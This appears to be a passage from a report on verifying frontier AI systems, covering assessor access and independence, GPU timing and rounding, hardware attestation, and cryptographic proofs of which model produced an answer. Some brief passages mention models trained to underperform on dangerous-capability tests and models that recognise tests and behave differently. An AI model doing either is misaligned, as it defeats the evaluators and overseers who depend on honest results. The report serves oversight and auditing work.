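| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

Time is a separate matter from the level of access, because white-box access is of little use to an assessor who has no time to use it. Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Some assessments also don't fit well on a single scale of access. For its October review, METR had a detailed internal document but no access to the model, so the review belongs at none of the three levels.

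The other main proposal grades how much confidence an audit can support. It comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which he wrote with more than 30 other researchers, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes level 1 as roughly today's practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, and level 4 as "treaty-grade". Countries that distrust each other would need something like level 4 before they relied on an agreement about AI, because the audit would have to work even if the developer were trying to cheat. Brundage also wants auditors to examine the whole organisation instead of one model at a time, which would make it possible to check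 claims like the one about monitoring.

People who agree on deeper access disagree about how assessors should use it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them. Cotra thinks this is premature while the claims are so vague and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. She wants assessors to investigate open questions and publish as much of the evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge the assessors as well as the company. The October review gives her some support, because the reviewers could assess Anthropic's argument but mainly lacked better evidence about the models. However, redactions limit her approach the most, since it relies on publishing evidence.

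Charnock and colleagues propose rules, agreed in advance, to limit that damage. Assessors would publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The assessors would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions.

### Who pays and who chooses

In most of these arrangements the developer chooses its assessor. Large developers will also choose their own auditors under a new Illinois law, SB 315, which requires them to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with its rules. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* has an appendix on the risks of these "auditee pays" models and the alternatives.

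The nonprofits try to avoid this by refusing money from developers. METR took no payment for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Similarly, AVERI accepts credits for using models but no cash from the leading developers, according to TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026). However, its donors include employees of those companies.

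An assessor can depend on a company for more than money. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. SE Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, and that it has too few staff for the job.

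METR called Anthropic's report far from adequate, which is evidence against the suspicion that METR is too friendly. But Anthropic had the right to veto that review. Readers see only the reviews that a developer has allowed, so they can't tell from those alone whether a harsher one existed.

The developer also decides how much access to give. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but finds that the agreements fall short of the pledge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors get their authority from the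 law, but SE Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes.

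## Closed hardware, and what sealed hardware can attest

Large models run on graphics processors and similar chips, whose makers explain how to program them but keep much of the internal design secret. Even an assessor who has the source code and the weights and works on site at the developer usually can't find out exactly how the chips work. This matters because the chip is part of the trusted base of any proof about software.

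The Dafny proof about adding the numbers from 0 to n, for example, assumes that i + 1 is one more than i, but nobody proves that the adder in a particular chip computes this correctly. The proof of the seL4 kernel also assumes correct hardware.

This is usually a safe assumption for ordinary arithmetic. Secrecy causes more trouble with details that a chip's public description omits, such as how long a program can take and how the chip rounds.

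### Worst-case running time

A program that works out the right braking command too late has failed. Engineers of safety-critical systems therefore calculate a worst-case execution time, an upper limit on how long the program can take.

Suppose a braking program has to finish within 10 milliseconds. Running alone, it takes 6 milliseconds, including 4 spent waiting for memory. Then three other cores (the parts of a chip that execute programs) start using the same memory. In the worst case, each of the braking program's requests waits behind one request from each of the other cores. The time spent on memory rises from 4 milliseconds to 16, and the total rises to 18.

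An engineer who knows the rule that decides which request goes first can calculate the 18 in advance and change the design. Without knowing the rule, the engineer can only take measurements, and the worst case may never occur during them.

Aviation regulators have guidance on this problem. In *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), the FAA asks applicants to identify every "interference channel" through which programs on different cores could disturb each other. It acknowledges that the interference happens inside proprietary mechanisms, and concludes that a simulation is less likely to reveal errors than a test on the real chip. Applicants who can't show that the programs are properly separated must test them with everything running at once. The FAA also suggests a "safety net" outside the chip to catch its failures, like the fallback in Simplex. EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors*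 (2022) is the European counterpart.

The guidance doesn't cover simultaneous multithreading, a common feature in which one core runs several programs at once, because industry and regulators don't yet know enough about it. It also exempts interactions with graphics processors that only work under another core's control, and gives no method for analysing what happens inside those processors.

### Graphics processors in safety-critical systems

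Graphics processors are harder to analyse because they run thousands of small calculations at once. In *GPU Devices for Safety-Critical Systems*, Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues sort the research into three problems: random hardware failures, systematic failures such as design mistakes, and whether tasks that share a processor stay independent. That independence depends heavily on scheduling rules that the makers don't publish.

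Researchers who guess a processor's rules can get them wrong. *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management* (Bakita and Anderson, 2024) showed that three published methods for guaranteeing response times rested on false assumptions. One assumed that jobs start in a predictable order, another that interrupting a task also stops its copying of data, and the third that copies in opposite directions never delay each other. Under all three methods, the processor could therefore exceed the guaranteed time limit.

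They found the real rules by experiment. In one test they gave an Nvidia processor nine independent queues of work. Eight started almost immediately, but the ninth waited until about 0.7 seconds into the test, although the processor had room for it. By default the software sets up only eight channels for passing on this kind of work, so the ninth queue had to share one. When they set up nine channels, all the queues ran together. The workload was artificial, but an engineer who didn't know about the channels would have had no reason to expect the delay.

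Bakita and Anderson guarantee their rules for nine processors released between 2016 and 2022. Older processors behaved too differently to include, and someone will have to repeat the experiments for newer ones. The same two researchers put this kind of knowledge to use in *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems*, which presents a way to divide one processor among several tasks.

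Timing can also be improved without knowledge of the internals. *UrgenGo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduler that controls when work reaches the processor. In tests on a self-driving bus, it missed 61% fewer deadlines than the best existing scheduler. But this result doesn't give a certifier the upper limit on time needed to prove that the brakes never miss a deadline.

In *Bounding the WCET of a GPU Thread Block with a Multi-Phase Representation*, Jeanmougin, Carle and Rochange (2025) write that guaranteeing a maximum running time for programs on graphics processors is an open problem, mainly because the processors' designs are closed and complex. They calculated upper limits for a simulated processor instead, because they could read the simulator's code. With a realistic memory delay, these limits were on average only 12–15% above the simulated running times.

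Jeanmougin and colleagues had to simplify the simulated processor to get these limits. For example, they assumed that memory requests never delay each other, which they admit is unlikely in practice. Their changes to its memory handling alone made it run 2.3 times as fast on average. The limits therefore don't apply to any chip on sale, and the researchers hope that makers who want to sell to this market will disclose the timing information.

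### Undocumented rounding

Graphics processors have special units for multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of the work in a neural network. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, explain that these units don't follow IEEE 754, the standard for how computers round. Following it would require more circuitry, and neural networks usually tolerate small errors.

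Three generations of Nvidia chips, the V100, A100 and H100, add numbers using 24, 25 and 26 bits respectively. Suppose a program asks for

1 + 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴

The V100 keeps 23 binary places after the point and cuts off the rest, so it loses both small numbers and returns 1. The A100 keeps one more place, so it includes them and returns 1 + 2⁻²³, which is larger by about one part in eight million.

Tiny rounding differences can change a language model's answer, as the Feynman prompt showed. Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani (2026), in *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores*, conclude that no software setting can make these cores give the same results on different devices. This is one reason a bit-for-bit rerun needs the same model of processor that the operator used. It also adds to the doubts about neural network proofs that assume exact arithmetic.

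Researchers can partly reconstruct the missing documentation. They choose inputs whose results reveal a particular rounding rule, write a software model of the unit, and compare the model with the chip on about ten million random inputs. Whenever the two disagree, they correct the model and start again. But one operation on 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers has about 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, so ten million tests cover only about one in 10⁷⁰ of them.

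Some reconstructions have turned out to be wrong. Khattak and colleagues found that AMD's MI100 adds some kinds of number at full precision, whereas an earlier study had reported three extra bits. *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication* (2025) corrected earlier accounts of Nvidia's rounding. It also showed that an algorithm designed to be more accurate than its predecessor was less accurate on some inputs.

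### Firmware, factories and open designs

Every chip also depends on firmware, the low-level software that its maker supplies. In *Want Predictable GPU Execution?*, Wagle, Tong and colleagues investigate unexplained timing glitches in programs for Nvidia processors and warn about system management interrupts. During such an interrupt, the firmware takes over the computer's main processor and everything else stops, including the operating system. Someone who had read every line of the application and the operating system still could not predict the interrupt.

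Most chip designers send their designs to another company for manufacture, and someone at the factory could also add a circuit. In *A2: Analog Malicious Hardware* (2016), Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan built a processor with a tiny extra circuit that collects a little electric charge each time a certain event occurs. When the event repeats often enough in quick succession, the circuit gives an ordinary program full control of the machine. Normal tests would almost never trigger it, just as random queries would almost never find a fault on one input in 2⁶⁴.

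Inspectors can look for such changes under an electron microscope. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) compared images of four chips with design files and found 37 of the 40 differences between them. The three it missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, and today's AI chips have much smaller ones. Inspectors also have to take a chip apart to photograph it, so they can check only a sample and have to assume that the other chips match.

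Comparing a chip with its design requires the design files, which makers of commercial processors rarely share. OpenTitan, a project that Google helped start in 2019, publishes the design and firmware of a small security chip that checks a computer's software when the computer starts. Production of the chip began in 2025. Outsiders can find mistakes in an open design, and inspectors can compare a chip with it, but publishing a design doesn't show that the factory followed it. The OpenTitan chip is also far simpler than a graphics processor, and no maker of leading AI chips has published a complete design.

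### How attestation works

Many modern processors include a trusted execution environment, a protected area with encrypted memory that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter. The chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running in that area.

Suppose a developer wants to run its secret model on a server that belongs to someone else:

1. **Measure.** As the protected area starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it loads. If several programs load in turn, each new measurement is the hash of the previous one combined with the hash of the next program. A program that loads later can add to this chain but can't erase what came before.
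2. **Sign.** The software in the protected area creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private. The chip then signs a statement containing the measurement, the public key and a random number that the developer has just sent. The signing key never leaves the chip.
3. **Compare.** The developer checks that the signature traces back to the chip's maker, that the measurement equals the published value for the approved software, and that the random number is the one it sent.
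4. **Release.** If all three checks succeed, the developer encrypts the weights with the public key and sends them. Only the protected area has the private key that decrypts them.

The random number prevents the server's owner from reusing an old statement after installing different software. The signed statement has to include the public key because the owner could otherwise send a genuine statement with their own key and obtain the weights.

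The published hash doesn't by itself show what the program does, so it is useful only if someone has examined the software behind it. Outsiders need either the source code and a reproducible build, or an inspector who has seen both.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies the method to a public agency that uses a language model to help score research proposals. The agency wants to keep the model and the scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. With attestation, an appeals board could confirm that the agency used the declared model and rules and that nobody changed the score afterwards, but not that the score was fair.

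Bicakci's design also uses a separate program, outside the protected area, to first remove hidden text and other tricks from the proposal, so the attestation covers only the cleaned version. The design records hashes of both versions, so an auditor with the original file and the cleaning program could repeat that step.

### Testing a secret model with secret questions

An auditor often wants to keep the test questions private, because a developer who saw them could train the model to pass. The developer wants to keep the weights private. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a way for both sides to send the questions and weights into the same protected area.

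Each side first checks the attestation, then uploads its part in encrypted form. The software runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the test code from interfering with anything else, and releases only an overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.

Later, a customer's question goes to a protected area that loads the model and stops unless its hash matches the one in the log. With each answer, the customer gets a signed record of the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. This record would establish which model answered, which black-box queries can't do. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that after an accident, the operator of a self-driving car could use such records to prove in court that an audited model was driving.

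They built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors. It tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, with 500 prompts each. The graphics processor in the comparison ran the model at 16 bits:

| Setup | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on general knowledge |
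|---|---|---|---|
| Protected area, 4 cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| Same number of cores, no protection | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| Graphics processor, no protection | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The audited setup cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor and was 110 times slower. The 21.7-fold cost in the paper's introduction compares the unprotected ordinary processor with the graphics processor.

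Most of the slowdown came from using an ordinary processor, since the protection reduced speed by only about 10%. The protection also roughly doubled the cost because it required renting a larger machine. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as fivefold with graphics processors that have their own protected mode.

A developer can use the same system to prove that the small model was compressed from the full one, and then rely on the small model's audit to offer customers the full model. The compression weakens this evidence, because a signed record of it doesn't show that the two models behave alike. Attestation also solves only part of the Volkswagen problem. It stops a developer from secretly swapping the model after the test, but the model may still recognise the test and behave differently during it.

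### Spot checks for models that don't fit

The largest models need many chips at once, and their weights exceed the memory of a typical protected area. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around these limits that checks only parts of the work. The provider runs or trains the model on its normal machines and divides the calculation into blocks. It saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends hashes of them to the customer. These hashes are commitments, meaning the provider can't change the numbers later without the customer noticing. The customer then picks some blocks at random, and a protected area on the provider's side recomputes them, so the weights stay private.

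The 3/n rule applies here too. If the provider falsified 5% of the blocks, 60 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching it. If it altered only one block in 10,000, the chance would be about 0.6%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a provider that falsifies many blocks to save money, but unlikely to catch one that makes a single well-chosen change.

Repeating a computation on a different processor won't give exactly the same numbers, because processors round differently, so the check has to accept small deviations. A dishonest provider could try to hide a change within that tolerance. Better documentation of the rounding would allow a stricter check.

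### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple uses attestation on a large scale to protect its customers' privacy. When an iPhone can't handle an AI request itself, it can send the request to Private Cloud Compute, a system of servers that Apple announced in June 2024 and built with its own chips.

Apple publishes the software for these servers and enters the measurement of each version in a public log that it can't edit without detection. Before sending anything, the phone checks the server's attestation against the log and encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed version can read it. The software has no remote login for Apple's staff, and Apple says it deletes the request after replying. Researchers can run the software on a Mac to look for faults, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious ones.

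If Apple wanted to spy on requests through this system, it would have to publish the software that did so or break its own checks. That is a much stronger assurance than a privacy policy. But Apple also makes the chips, issues the keys and writes the phone software that performs the check, and it has published the source code of only some parts. Customers still have to trust Apple in all of these roles. The evidence also covers only privacy, not whether the answer is right.

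### What users of attestation still have to trust

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the following:

- **The maker's keys.** Whoever holds them can sign a false statement about any computer. In the *Attestable Audits* prototype, Amazon designed the protection, runs the data centre and vouches for the keys.
- **The firmware.** A bug there can expose everything in the protected area. The measurement usually includes the firmware version, so that users can reject one with a known fault.
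- **The design.** According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the protected mode of Nvidia's graphics processors itself has proprietary components and undocumented functions. A customer can switch it on with a single command, but a researcher who wants to know whether it works has to reverse-engineer it.
- **Physical security.** The owner of the server can open it and attach equipment.

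Researchers published attacks in 2025 that broke some of these protections, and Intel and AMD responded that their products aren't designed to stop someone who can physically tamper with a server. That limit may be acceptable to a hospital that rents machines in a guarded data centre and mainly fears hackers, but it is a serious problem for an audit, because the developer being audited may own the data centre and have physical access to the servers.

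### Countries that distrust each other's chips

Physical access becomes the main difficulty when the two sides are rival states. Suppose two countries agree not to train any model above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other is complying, but neither would trust evidence from the other's chips or let foreign inspectors read its weights. They would also struggle to find a neutral inspector both trusted.

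*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing the inspector with a device. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second, much simpler processor. All the chip's data would pass through this processor, which could sign statements such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the signing keys and could also destroy the chip.

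Both countries would need to read the full design of the second processor and the enclosure, and to monitor how factories make them. The AI chip could stay largely secret, which makes the proposal more realistic than asking Nvidia to publish everything. Someone would also have to control the updates, and the device could block a chip that missed one, so a country would be unlikely to accept the arrangement if its rival could withhold them.

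Nobody has built such a device yet, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to compromise on security. They also point out that a developer could train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities. The device would then accurately report a misleading score. A limit on the amount of computation is easier to verify, but it is a weaker indicator of danger.

Another option, which Schnabl and colleagues suggest, is to run the same audit on protected hardware from several makers, so that each side can rely on the kind it trusts. This makes false results harder to produce but puts the secrets at greater risk. Suppose each of three kinds has a 10% chance of being broken, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker can falsify all three results is then 0.1% (0.1³), but the chance that at least one kind leaks the weights is about 27% (1 − 0.9³). Rivals who care about secrecy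 as much as honesty would be worse off than with a single kind.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends against relying on any single method and describes six that are largely independent. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A state that could forge its chips' signatures would still have to stop every engineer who knew about the forgery from revealing it.

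## Cryptographic proofs about a model that stays secret

Anyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the company that made the chip. A cryptographic proof doesn't need a special chip, so the owner of a secret model can run it on any hardware and prove that a particular answer came from a particular set of weights, without revealing the weights. Anyone with an ordinary computer can check the proof, and a dishonest owner has practically no chance of faking one.

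Until recently, these proofs were practical only for small models. In November 2026 Anthropic released a system that produces them for a model with 400 billion parameters. Producing the proofs takes 70 to 95 times as much computing time as running the model normally.

### Commitments

A commitment lets someone fix a value in advance while keeping it secret until later. Suppose Alice wants to show that she can predict an election without announcing her prediction beforehand. She joins her predicted winner's name to a long random number and publishes the hash of the result. After the election she reveals the name and the number, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with the one she published.

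Alice can't change her prediction, because nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash. The random number keeps the prediction secret until she reveals it. If she hashed only her prediction, anyone could hash each candidate's name and see which one matched.

The same idea works for billions of weights. The owner hashes each weight together with its own random number, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash remains, which the owner publishes. To reveal one weight out of 2³⁰ (about a billion) while keeping the others secret, the owner supplies that weight, its random number and 30 other hashes. Together, these are enough to recompute the published hash.

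### Zero-knowledge proofs

Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. He puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same, you could only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red, because you have told him only whether he swapped them, which he already knew.

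Proofs about neural networks also use random questions. Most of the work in a network is multiplying tables of numbers, and checking a product takes much less work than computing it. Say a server multiplies the table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the table with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct result has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the server returns 51 instead of 50. The checker picks two random numbers, such as 3 and 5, and does three short calculations:

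- The second table gives 5 · 3 + 6 · 5 = 45 and 7 · 3 + 8 · 5 = 61.
- Applying the first table to 45 and 61 gives 45 + 2 · 61 = 167 and 3 · 45 + 4 · 61 = 379.
- The server's result gives 19 · 3 + 22 · 5 = 167 and 43 · 3 + 51 · 5 = 384.

The last numbers should match but don't, so the server's result is wrong. For tables with 5,000 rows and columns, this check needs about 1,700 times fewer multiplications than computing the product. Such proofs need commitments, which lock in the server's result before it learns the random numbers. Otherwise, the server could choose a wrong result that passes.

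Real systems use a more elaborate check called sumcheck. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain that it reduces a sum of 2ⁿ terms to n short rounds of question and answer. The prover can mix random numbers into its answers so that they reveal nothing about the weights. The prover can also generate the questions itself by hashing everything it has committed to so far. It can't choose the hash's output, so the questions are still unpredictable, and the result is a file anyone can check later.

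### A redesigned visa lottery

Kroll and colleagues combined these tools in a redesign of the US visa lottery, years before anyone could prove much about a large neural network. In the existing lottery, applicants could not tell an honest draw from one that officials had repeated until they liked the result. Even an honest draw could go wrong. The State Department cancelled one in 2011 because, owing to a programming error, more than 90% of the winners came from the first two days of a 30-day registration period. Publishing all the applications would help outsiders find such errors but would expose the private details of millions of people.

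In the redesign, the draw runs roughly like this:

1. The department publishes the selection program and a commitment to a secret random number.
2. When registration closes, it publishes a commitment to every application. Applicants can check that theirs is included, and the department can no longer change the list.
3. Someone draws a second random number in public, for example with numbered balls.
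4. The department combines the two numbers and gives the result to the program as its random seed.
5. Each applicant receives a zero-knowledge proof that their own result follows from the published program, the combined seed and the committed applications.

Suppose there are ten applicants, numbered 0 to 9. The department has committed to 7 and the public draw gives 8. The sum is 15, so applicant 5 wins. Neither the department nor the people who ran the public draw could have arranged this, because the department fixed its number before anyone knew the 8, and the people who ran the draw didn't know the 7.

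Applicants learn nothing about each other, but they can be sure that the department drew only once and followed its published rule. The department could still add invented people to the list before it publishes the commitments, because the commitments fix the list but don't prove that the people on it are real.

### Which model answered?

A customer of an online AI service sends a prompt and gets text back. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways the provider could save money without the customer noticing. It could send the request to a smaller or older model, store the weights less precisely, skip some layers, drop the earlier part of a long conversation, or return a saved answer to a similar question. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) adds that services that route requests between several companies' models could secretly substitute a cheaper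 one. It also warns that the output is not a reliable way to tell which model was used, even when the answers are good. Asking the model for its name doesn't help, because a provider can instruct any model to give any name.

The easiest check is a statistical test. Suppose that, when asked for a random number from 1 to 10, the genuine model returns 7 in 60% of cases and a cheaper model does so in 40%. In 100 queries the genuine model will return 7 about 60 times, give or take about 5, so a count of 40 would expose the cheaper one. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, built a test that compares whole answers in a similar way. They applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the weights Meta had released. This doesn't prove fraud, since a provider might have compressed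 or adjusted the model for good reasons, but customers may not have known.

A small amount of cheating is much harder to detect. If the provider diverts only 5% of requests to the cheaper model, the share of 7s falls from 60% to 59%, and a tester needs about 20,000 queries to be fairly sure of the difference. A provider that recognises the test prompts can also send all of them to the genuine model.

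The test also requires a trustworthy sample of the genuine model's answers. Anyone can produce one for Llama because its weights are public. For a closed model, the only source may be the company being tested, so a customer can detect that the model has changed since last month but can't tell which model is answering now.

Someone who holds the weights can do better by running the prompt again and comparing the results. If the provider sends a compact fingerprint of the network's internal activity with each answer, the checker can allow for rounding differences and doesn't need fully deterministic inference. According to Song, these checks are effective if the checker has the weights, the complete text that the model read and the random seed. A customer of a closed model has neither the weights nor the seed, and often sees only part of the text because the provider hides its own instructions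 and the model's reasoning. An inspector on the developer's premises could have all three, but everyone else would then have to trust the inspector.

### From a commitment to a checked answer

A cryptographic proof lets the customer check the answer without any of this private material. It takes four steps:

1. **Commit.** The developer publishes a commitment to the weights when it releases the model.
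2. **Run.** The provider runs the model on the customer's prompt and sends the answer.
3. **Prove.** The provider writes the calculation as equations between whole numbers. It then proves that the committed weights and the prompt satisfy all of them and lead to this answer.
4. **Check.** The customer gives the commitment, the prompt, the answer and the proof to a checker, which accepts or rejects them.

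Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that customers must not get the commitment from the server that answers them, because a dishonest server could commit to the cheaper model. An assessor who has tested a model could publish its commitment with the results, and customers could then confirm that the tested model is the one answering them. Customers also need the complete text that the model read. If the provider has added hidden instructions, the proof is about that longer text and doesn't match the prompt the customer sent.

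Such a proof shows which computation ran, but not whether the model is safe or its answer correct. *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes an example from Anthropic's researchers. A developer might say that an advanced security model has checked his software for vulnerabilities. A proof could confirm that this model produced the review, but it would be just as valid if the model had missed a serious flaw.

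The third step uses nearly all the computing resources. Xia and colleagues explain that AI chips work fastest with numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proof systems use numbers of 31 to 256 bits. The prover must also account for every intermediate value in the network, and these take up far more memory than the model. Proving one step of fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion parameters involved about 2.9 terabytes of data in total, and an 80-gigabyte processor could manage this only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

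### FlashProve

Anthropic's system, FlashProve, hides the weights and works with a single Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Its developers, who included researchers from EPFL and MIT, tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. This model from Meta has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, and the prover has to deal only with those 17 billion. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, give these figures:

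- **Commitment:** Making it takes 39 minutes, once per model, and covers about 16 million requests. A customer downloads 6.5 MB.
- **Proof:** The system handles about 111 tokens per second when it works on 24 requests together, and 17 per second on a single request. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 MB.
- **Check:** An ordinary processor needs 17 seconds with 24 threads, or 21 seconds with one.

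Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one other system had produced a proof for this model, and that it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At full speed, FlashProve needs about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens. A batch of 24 full-length requests contains 24,576 tokens, so customers would wait almost four minutes for their proofs.

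Proving an answer still takes 70 to 95 times as much processor time as generating it, so proving a one-cent answer would cost about 70 to 95 cents.

The first limit is length. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, roughly 750 English words, and many people send longer documents.

Another limit is that the proof covers a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers, whereas providers normally use rounded decimals. Solberg reports that the most probable next token differed between the whole-number and 16-bit versions at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. If each token had a 6.8% chance of differing, a 100-token answer would match throughout only about once in a thousand tries (0.932¹⁰⁰). Unless a provider serves the whole-number version, it therefore can't always prove an honest answer.

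The proof may also cover less of the answer than a customer would assume. By default it shows only that one token is the most probable continuation of the text before it. An optional setting covers every token in a stored answer, but applies a looser test to each. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that most services use to vary their answers. If a provider cuts an answer short, the proof system accepts it as complete.

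The researchers proved the protocol's main security properties in Lean, partly because Claude helped build the system and Claude's choices can be hard to audit. A fast checker for daily use and a slow one written in Lean agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand. Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. A bug there shouldn't make a correct checker accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights, which the program has to hide.

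Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress". As Сизов reports, neither it nor any other lab plans to deploy the system.

Razzaq says regulators could use these proofs to confirm that chips are answering customers and not training a new model. A proof of an answer can't establish this on its own, because it doesn't identify the chip that did the work or show what else that chip was doing. A regulator would also need to know how many chips a company has and how much work they can do.

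### Rival systems

Other systems prove different things, so their speeds aren't directly comparable. The figures for zkLLM and DeepProve come from Xia and colleagues:

| System | Model | What one proof covers | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | One pass over a text of 2,048 tokens | 0.39 s | A100 graphics processor |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | A whole generated text | 0.34–0.47 s | Ordinary server processors |
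| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | A whole answer, including random choices and where it stops | 0.023 s | RTX PRO 6000 graphics processor |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | By default, one token after a text of up to 1,024 tokens | 0.009 s | H100 graphics processor |

zkLLM and DeepProve take about the same time per token, but zkLLM's model is a hundred times larger and it runs on much faster hardware. Xia and colleagues also list a company's blog post that reports 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one H100, working on a single request. FlashProve manages 17 in that situation, though for a different model.

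Sable covers more of the answer than FlashProve. It handles up to 16,384 tokens, and the customer contributes a random number to the seed, so the provider can't pick whichever random choices suit it. A proof for 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds to make and costs about 6.4 cents.

Sable also calculates in whole numbers. The most likely next token in its version of Qwen2.5-32B matches the original's at 86.3% of positions. The mismatches don't necessarily make the answers worse, since two different tokens can both be good choices. The whole-number versions of two related Qwen3 models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

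But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and a provider that used it for a closed model would gradually publish the weights. Each proof reveals 153 random pieces out of 2²² (about 4.2 million) for every section of the committed weights. The commitment uses an error-correcting code that doubles the length of the data, so any half of the pieces is enough to reconstruct the rest. After T proofs, the expected share that a customer has seen is

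1 − e^(−153T/2²²)

which reaches one half when T is about 19,000. A busy service could answer that many requests within minutes. Solberg therefore recommends the present system only for models whose weights are already public, and plans to add a layer that hides them.

### Spot checks

Checking only part of the work makes a proof much cheaper. Suppose a provider has falsified a share σ of the steps in a calculation, and the checker examines k steps at random. Each check misses the cheating with probability 1 − σ, so the chance of catching it at least once is

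P = 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With 20 checks, a provider that falsified half of the steps goes undetected about one time in a million. A provider that falsified a tenth of the steps is caught about 88% of the time, and one that falsified a hundredth is caught only about 18% of the time.

The same formula applies to whole answers. If a provider had to prove one answer in a hundred, and each proof took 72 times the normal computing time, its total computing time would rise by 72% instead of 7,200%. A customer who sends 10,000 requests a month would then receive 100 proofs. If the provider diverted 5% of requests to a cheaper model, the chance of catching it within the month would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. This works only if the customer chooses which answers to check after receiving them, and if an honest provider can always produce the proof.

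*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to spot-check the computation behind a single answer. The provider commits to the value of every unit in the network. The checker picks a random output unit and recomputes its value from the weights and the units that feed into it. It then picks one of those units and repeats the step until it reaches the prompt. The researchers first tried checking isolated units, but two different models tended to disagree only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass.

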